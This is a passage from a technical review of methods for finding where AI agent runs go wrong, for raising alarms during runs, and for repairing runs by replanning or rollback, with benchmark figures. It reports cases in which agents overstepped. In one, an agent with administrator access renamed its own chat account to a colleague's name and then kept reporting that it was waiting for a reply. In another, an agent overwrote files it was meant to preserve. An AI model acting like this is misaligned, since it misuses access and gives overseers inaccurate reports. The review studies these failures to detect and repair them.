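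Scout ranked each run by the probability that it was correct, so these gains show that it can tell good runs from bad ones, which doesn't require locating an error. Fan and colleagues offer more direct evidence that step labels help a judge choose among attempts. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 with extended reasoning choose among eight attempts at questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Its success rate was 56.6 per cent when it judged only whether an attempt had succeeded and 64.2 per cent when it also used its labels for the steps. With two other judges, the gain was only about 2 percentage points.

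Scout's method needs thousands of labelled steps. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that such labels are costly and often ambiguous, and proposes an attribution method that doesn't need them.

### Searching through the dependencies

A model can also get more information from a log by working through it in a fixed order. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this in four stages.

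1. The model reads the task, the agents' roles and tools, and the wrong final answer, and writes down how a good run should have gone. It doesn't see the steps yet, so the agent's flawed reasoning can't influence this expectation. The model then summarises the log at three levels of detail and marks suspicious steps.
2. It labels how each suspicious step relates to the later ones. A later step may build on the earlier one, repeat it, correct it, ignore it, lead to a new error or go nowhere. The method discards steps whose effects can't have reached the final answer.
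3. It checks the three most likely candidates. For each, it asks whether the step introduced the error or inherited it, and whether correcting the step would have produced the right answer. If several pass, it takes the earliest.
4. It compares the chosen step with the two steps before and after it, and argues for and against each one.

In the council's run, the second stage would eliminate the division by households because the agent corrected it. Steps 3 and 14 could both pass the third stage, and the method would then choose step 3. But this depends on the model having already flagged step 3 as suspicious.

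This method needs only the full log and the knowledge that the answer was wrong, with no training or reruns. It does require many judgements, since ten suspicious steps already form 45 pairs and each pair needs a label. The second half of the third stage also rests only on the model's judgement, because nobody corrects the step and reruns the task.

FALAT's best scores on Who&When are 46.0 per cent for the CaptainAgent runs, using MiniMax 2.5, and 29.1 per cent for the Magentic-One runs, using DeepSeek V3.2. CHIEF, an earlier method that reconstructs a graph of causes, reached 37.3 and 10.3 per cent with the same two models. When Rafi and colleagues removed FALAT's three-level summaries, accuracy fell by 10.3 points on the shorter CaptainAgent runs and 5.0 on the longer Magentic-One runs. Removing the labels for how steps relate lowered accuracy by 4.7 and 3.4 points, and the 3.4-point drop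 amounts to two of the 58 Magentic-One runs.

*DeFA* (2026) gives further evidence that the relations matter. It tested a similar method on 300 text runs from Who&When Pro, a harder successor to the original benchmark. Leaving out the relations lowered accuracy even when the model judged the same steps.

### Following each error to its end

Qi and colleagues look at what happened after each mistake instead of how the steps depend on one another. Their method, TRAJDEBUG, uses a model to check each step against the run up to that point, giving it recent steps in detail and summaries of earlier ones. To report an error, the model must quote both the wrong statement and what it contradicts, such as the task, an earlier result or another part of the same step.

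The method then groups errors that contradict the same thing. For each group, it checks whether the agent later corrected the error and whether the error affected the end of the run, for example through a wrong order or a broken requirement. An error that the agent corrected only after more than half the run also counts as affecting the end, because it used up time and steps. The method drops errors that the agent corrected quickly and uncorrected errors that had no effect. A model then chooses the decisive step from the rest.

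In the council's run, the method should find step 8, where the households contradict the question, then drop it because the agent corrected the error two steps later. It should keep step 14, the decisive step, where the agent's figure contradicts the minutes and stays in the report. It would miss the origin of the error at step 3, because there was not yet anything for that step to contradict.

The researchers tested TRAJDEBUG with the open model Qwen3-235B on seven datasets, including 486 failed runs they labelled themselves. TRAJDEBUG found the first wrong step in 34.1 per cent of runs, averaged over the datasets. The same model scored 25.7 per cent when they simply asked it for the step, and the best of the larger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 31.3 per cent. TRAJDEBUG's advantage was clearest on coding runs averaging 120 steps, where it found 21 of 86 errors and the best prompted models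 found 15. On 400 customer-service runs, it found the step in one more run than Gemini did.

Methods with more stages don't always get better results. Qi and colleagues also ran CHIEF, AgentRx and a third multi-stage method with Qwen3-235B, and all three scored below the plain prompt. Their own method also scored below it when they replaced the summaries with a truncated log. Their method has to examine every step closely at least once, so longer runs take more computation.

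In these 486 runs, the errors labeled as decisive often came in the middle or later part, because the agents first questioned the customer or explored the code before making the decisions that affected the outcome.

### Correcting a step and running it again

All the scores so far measure agreement with someone's label. A more direct test is to correct the suspected step, let the agent continue, and see whether it succeeds. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes several methods that use such replays. REFLECT, by Lin, Wang and colleagues, proposes a step, patches it and replays the run to check the diagnosis. AgenTracer uses replays and planted faults to produce labelled examples, then trains an 8-billion-parameter model on them. Only training requires replays, so a diagnosis needs just the trained model and the log. According to Rafi and colleagues, AgenTracer's model finds 37.3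 per cent of the labelled steps in the CaptainAgent runs and 20.7 per cent in the Magentic-One runs.

Other methods use the replay itself to measure how a step affects the outcome. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar et al., 2026) changes individual steps to identify which ones caused the failure, then searches for the smallest edit that turns the failure into a success. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the same agent choose again at one step and measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts.

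Replaying requires restoring the environment exactly, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp found easy to get wrong. It can also take a lot of computation. Testing every step of a 66-step run with five continuations each would take about 11,000 agent steps if each continuation ended at step 66. Proposing a few candidate steps first, as REFLECT does, avoids most of this computation.

A successful rerun doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right, because the agent might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. When Qi and colleagues gave an agent TRAJDEBUG's advice about its failed runs, about half of the new attempts succeeded, compared with 42 per cent when the advice came from a plain prompt. They didn't report how many would have succeeded without advice.

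Canale and Soulis therefore subtract the result of a placebo. They restore the environment to the moment before the chosen step, replace the agent's action with the one the diagnosing model proposes, and let the agent finish five times. They then do the same with the agent's original action. The score is

repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

The model may change only one action, and the environment discards any free text in that action, so the model can't pass the agent a plan. The test used 62 failed runs from a simulated retailer's back office, averaging 66 steps. These runs were deliberately hard to rescue, and on average only 3.5 per cent of continuations with the agent's own action succeeded.

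The researchers tested 13 models, including some newer than those in the label-based tests. Grok 4.7 scored highest, raising the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra came eighth and Claude Fable 5.1 twelfth, but none of the differences between models was statistically reliable. The Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting because at that setting they reached the output limit before answering. For the smallest of them, Claude Haiku 5.5, the higher setting added 15.2 points. Five of the 62 failures could not be repaired by any model.

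These scores look much better than the label-based ones partly because the target is easier. Any step counts if one new action there would make the run succeed. In the council's case, an agent could still have delivered €100 if it had reopened the accounts and noticed the headings at step 24, which was 21 steps after the error. The choice of step did matter, though, since a strong model's score fell by 17.1 points when Canale and Soulis forced it to act only at the last step.

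Always naming the last step as the first wrong one is reportedly correct 67 to 96 per cent of the time on some existing benchmarks. This rule would usually be wrong on TRAVERSE, where most failed runs end with a correct step. A high attribution score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of a simple rule like this on the same runs.

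## Alarms during a run and the repair that follows

By the time someone has diagnosed a failed run, the agent may already have deleted files or sent emails. A checker that monitors the agent during the run can raise an alarm early enough to prevent some of this harm. But it has less evidence, because the later steps that might expose an early error haven't happened yet. It may also have to decide again after every step whether to raise an alarm.

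### How false alarms add up

If a check wrongly flags a correct step with probability f, and its errors are independent, the share of correct n-step runs with at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f at 1 per cent, the check flags 39 per cent of correct 50-step runs and 63 per cent of correct 100-step runs. To flag only 5 per cent of the 50-step runs, f would have to be about 0.1 per cent. In practice, a judge's errors are seldom independent, since a misreading of the task at step 5 will probably persist at step 6, so its false alarms fall in fewer runs than the formula predicts.

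Repeated checks also give a judge more chances to notice an error that persists. If the judge has a 20 per cent chance of spotting a wrong note at each step, it has an 89 per cent chance of doing so within ten steps, again assuming the checks are independent.

Checking at fewer points also limits false alarms. Suppose a run has one check when the agent accepts the task, six when it stores a fact and one before it delivers the result. A 1 per cent false-alarm rate per check then adds up to 8 per cent. In the council's run, the first check could record that the question is about residents, which would help to catch the division by households. A check on stored facts would pass the €4.16 million, which has a genuine source, but it could record what the figure is meant to measure. The last check could then compare that record with the minutes before the council saw the report, but by then the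 agent would have wasted ten steps on charts and wording.

A check matters most before an action that nobody can undo. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* bases the need for monitoring on the stakes of an action, how easily someone can reverse it, and how much freedom the agent has. Its examples of irreversible actions are payments, deleting or overwriting data, and sending messages.

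Checks can also become more frequent when a run looks doubtful. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) let a reviewing model choose when to check the run next, and the agent could also request a review. With DeepSeek-V3 on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, this system solved 76.8 per cent of tasks, compared with 69.0 per cent when reviews came at fixed intervals. When the agent could not request reviews, fixed intervals did slightly better, solving 74.5 per cent against 72.3 per cent. The percentages are consistent with 271 tasks, which would make the last difference six tasks.

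### AgentForesight

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to judge runs in progress. After every step, the model reads the run so far and either lets the run continue or raises an alarm that names the decisive step and the agent responsible. It has no access to later steps or to whether the run will fail.

The researchers collected 2,272 runs in mathematics, coding and question answering with web search, 1,158 of them correct and 1,114 faulty. A correct run had to reach the right answer without tool errors, and a language model had to confirm that every step served its purpose. Some of the faulty runs were copies of correct ones with a planted error, which the researchers kept only if the task then failed. For the others, which had failed naturally, GPT-5.4 proposed decisive steps in five separate attempts, and at least two of three further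 checks had to accept the chosen step.

In the first of two training stages, the model learned from pairs of partial runs that differed by one step. It learned to let the run continue if it ended just before the decisive step, and to raise an alarm if it included that step. In the second stage, the model earned a reward for letting sound partial runs continue. The reward for an alarm was larger the closer the named step was to the labelled one, and it also depended on naming the right agent.

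The test used 169 correct and 163 faulty runs from the same collection. The table's first numeric column is derived from the published F1 scores and the other two columns.

| Auditor | Faulty runs flagged | Right step named | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight | 77% | 60% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 87% | 54% | 43% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88% | 38% | 86% |

AgentForesight scored an overall F1 of 66.4 for finding the exact step, compared with 46.6 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its main advantage is that it rarely interrupts a correct run. It raised four false alarms, three of them in mathematics runs where one agent briefly reported a wrong result and then corrected itself. A checker that has to decide immediately can't take later corrections into account.

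The runs averaged only 11.5 steps. If false alarms are independent and the correct runs had this average length, AgentForesight's false-alarm rate is about 0.2 per cent per step. At that rate, it would flag 10 per cent of correct 50-step runs and 19 per cent of correct 100-step runs. These estimates are rough because they are based on only four false alarms.

How early the model warns is less clear. The step it named was on average 0.59 steps from the labelled one, but this distance doesn't measure the delay before the alarm. A model that reads up to step 9 and then correctly identifies step 4 as the error has a distance of zero, even though its alarm came five steps late.

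AgentForesight also did much better in mathematics and coding (F1 of 77 and 79) than in question answering (49). All the faulty coding runs and most of the faulty mathematics runs had planted errors, while most question-answering failures were natural. The lower score may therefore better reflect how well AgentForesight detects natural failures, although the tasks differ in other ways too.

The researchers report that AgentForesight named the right step in 57.7 per cent of runs from Who&When, and GPT-4.1 in 38.1 per cent. These percentages match 15 of 26 runs and 16 of 42, which suggests that they exclude runs in which the model raised no alarm. If so, the two models found about the same number of errors, but AgentForesight raised alarms in fewer runs.

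### Hard tasks and runs that are going wrong

When failures occur naturally, a checker can often tell failed runs from successful ones by recognising which tasks are hard. It can't do this with planted errors, because a run with a planted error has the same task as the correct run it came from. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent tried two programming tasks ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. Suppose a predictor ignores what happens in the runs and gives every attempt at the first task a 10 per cent risk of failure and every attempt at the second a 90 per cent risk. Its AUC is 0.90 over all 20 runs but 0.50 within either task, no better than chance.

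The same thing happens on a large scale. In 80,036 coding runs by three Llama 3 models, a predictor given only the model's failure rate on its other attempts at the same task had an AUC of 0.945. A predictor that used the current run was much worse at telling a model's failed attempts at a task from its successful ones, with an AUC of 0.52 after two turns, 0.60 after ten and 0.65 after twenty. For a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder, this AUC stayed at about 0.50 for the first twenty turns. Across 17 models on another benchmark, failures were generally harder to predict for more capable models.

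Some tests also use information that a live checker doesn't have. Scoring a run a quarter of the way through requires knowing how long it will be, and length helps to predict failure. One published predictor had an AUC of 0.63 at the quarter mark but 0.57 after a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of the run. Lee's proposed monitor, which would restart runs at the three-quarter mark, has the same problem, because nobody knows where that mark is until the run ends.

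Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then used recorded runs to simulate stopping doubtful attempts after five turns and using the saved computation on other tasks. Adding this monitor to a system that already favoured easy tasks needing little computation did not increase the number of tasks solved. Stopping early would have helped only if the monitor's AUC within tasks had reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget, but the early monitors they tested had AUCs of about 0.50 to 0.55.

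That is strong evidence against abandoning runs because of a general prediction of failure. It applies less to an alarm that points to a specific contradiction, such as two different totals for the same year, because someone can check it without predicting how the run will end.

Two other studies support waiting for better evidence. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that a model's uncertainty during a run is a poor predictor of failure until near the end, and favours retrying after the run over interrupting it. In *Divergent Paths* (2026), a predictor stopped a run only if it was at least 90 per cent confident of success or failure. On one benchmark it stopped 45 per cent of runs early, and 84 per cent of its predictions for those runs were correct. On another it stopped 37 per cent, and 90 per cent were correct. Some of its confidence may again have come from recognising which tasks were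 easy or hard.

### What an alarm is worth

Acting on a false alarm can ruin a run that would have succeeded. Let p be the share of runs that would fail, s the share of those that the check flags, and f the share of good runs that it flags. If the response rescues a share g of the flagged failures and ruins a share h of the flagged good runs, the success rate changes by

p × s × g − (1 − p) × f × h

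Suppose 5 per cent of runs would fail, and responding to alarms rescues 30 per cent of flagged failures but ruins 10 per cent of flagged good runs. The success rate would then rise by 0.9 percentage points with AgentForesight's detection and false-alarm rates, but fall by 2.8 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. If half of all runs would fail, it would rise by about 11 points with either. A noisy alarm that helps an unreliable agent can therefore harm a reliable one. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a study in which a model that predicted failure well on recorded runs lowered the success rate when its alarms interrupted live ones.

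### Ways to repair a run

When a laboratory discovers that the blood in Mr Jansen's tube isn't his, it rejects the sample and asks for a new one. If it has already sent a report, it must issue a correction covering every result from that tube, not just the one that looked odd.

An agent has more options. The table shows what each would do in the council's run if a program raised an alarm at step 14 because the two totals differed.

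| Repair | What it changes | Likely result in the council's run |
|---|---|---|
| Retry the last action | One step | The agent opens the same minutes and still has €4.16 million in its notes |
| Replan | The next steps | A new plan uses the same total and arrives at €80 |
| Restore the state before step 3 | Everything since then | The agent reads the same mislabelled column again, unless it keeps a note about the minutes |
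| Remove the false belief and everything derived from it | The total, the amount per resident and the remark about bridges | The agent keeps the population figure and the minutes, and has to find the total again |

The last method comes closest to what the laboratory does. It requires a record of which facts each result used, so that a program can start from the wrong total and find everything calculated from it. Decisions are harder to trace than sums, since a log of calculations would not show that the agent dismissed the minutes because it trusted its own figure. Wang and colleagues describe REVISE, a system that recomputes only the work that a change has invalidated, but it also depends on a record of these links.

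### A new plan with the old belief

Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company that shows why a new plan may not be enough. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague, addressing the message to Alex. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply.

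Nothing interrupted that run, but suppose a rule against stalled runs had stopped the agent after ten turns and required a new plan. The agent still believes that Alex has received the question, so it sensibly plans to send a reminder. The reminder goes to the same wrong colleague, and the agent waits again. Ten turns later the rule raises another alarm, and the agent decides to send a more urgent message. Both plans are reasonable if Alex has the question, but neither includes checking whether Alex received it.

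To end the loop, the agent has to drop the belief that it has asked Alex, along with the conclusions that a reply is due and that Alex is slow to answer. It can then look up the right account and send the question there. Restoring the agent's notes to an earlier point might also remove the belief, but the renamed account would stay renamed, because the chat system stores the name.

The new plans in the failed runs that Wang's group examined typically had the same weakness.

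### What rollback has achieved

In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a system that saves an agent's files and context (the text its model reads) before every decision. When the agent is stuck, it chooses an earlier point and writes a note about what it has learned. The system then restores the files and context to that point and adds the note.

The system was tested on 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of requirements. Every time the agent submitted its work, a program showed the agent the first requirement it had not met. The table shows how many tasks GPT-5.4 solved with different parts of the system switched on.

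| What the agent could restore or keep | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it carried on from where it was) | 62.2% |
| Files, context and note | 87.8% |
| Context and note, but not files | 43.9% |
| Files and note, but not context | 65.9% |
| Files and context, but no note | 51.2% |

Restoring the context without the files was worse than restoring nothing, presumably because the agent's record no longer matched the files. Going back without a note was also worse, perhaps because the agent repeated its mistakes.

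In one task, an agent ran a program with the wrong setting and overwrote six deliberately damaged test files that it was supposed to preserve. An agent that continued from there could not recreate their exact contents. One that started over recovered the files but lost its finished repairs, and it failed in all 26 new attempts. The agent with AgentRewind went back to just before it overwrote the files, kept the repairs and completed the task.

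The researchers also took 50 runs that had got stuck and continued each from identical copies, once with the ability to rewind and once without. Agents that could rewind solved 30 per cent of the tasks, compared with 8 per cent for those that could not.

These tasks favour rollback, because Zhuang and colleagues built them around operations that ordinary tools can't undo. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the gain over carrying on was smaller, from 78.7 to 83.1 per cent, or about four tasks. Unlike the council's agent, the agents also had a reliable alarm, a program that flagged their work whenever it was wrong.

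Yu and colleagues also found that rollback and notes work better together. On ScienceWorld, DeepSeek-V3 solved 67.9 per cent of tasks without any recovery method, 69.4 per cent with rollback alone, 70.5 per cent with notes alone and 76.8 per cent with both. Their system looks for the latest saved state without the cause of the failure, so the agent keeps as much good work as possible. The notes include lessons about the task but omit claims about the current state, because rollback can make those claims wrong. For example, a note that a door is open may be false after a rollback to before the agent opened it.

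Rollback can also make an agent solve fewer tasks. In the same test, an older method called GA-Rollback solved 53.5 per cent of the tasks, fewer than the agent solved with no recovery method. It rolled back about three times per task, compared with about once for the new system.

### Effects outside the agent

AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's workspace. It can't undo network requests or changes made by outside services. For example, it can't unsend an email, and reversing a payment requires a separate refund, which may fail.

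Restoring an agent to an earlier state can repeat an outside effect, such as a payment, if the restored agent has no record of it. Wang and colleagues cite a study that demonstrated double payments this way. Retrying carries the same risk when a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost. In one test they cite, a simple retry after a lost confirmation duplicated the outside effect in 53 per cent of trials.

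Systems commonly attach a unique key to each request so that the service can recognise and ignore repeats. In another test cited by Wang's group, this reduced duplicates from 28 to 4 per cent. The method works less well if the software derives the key from the request's wording, because an agent may word the second attempt differently. Where a delay is acceptable, a system can instead hold outgoing messages and payments until a final check has passed, so that mistakes caught by then need no repair outside the agent.
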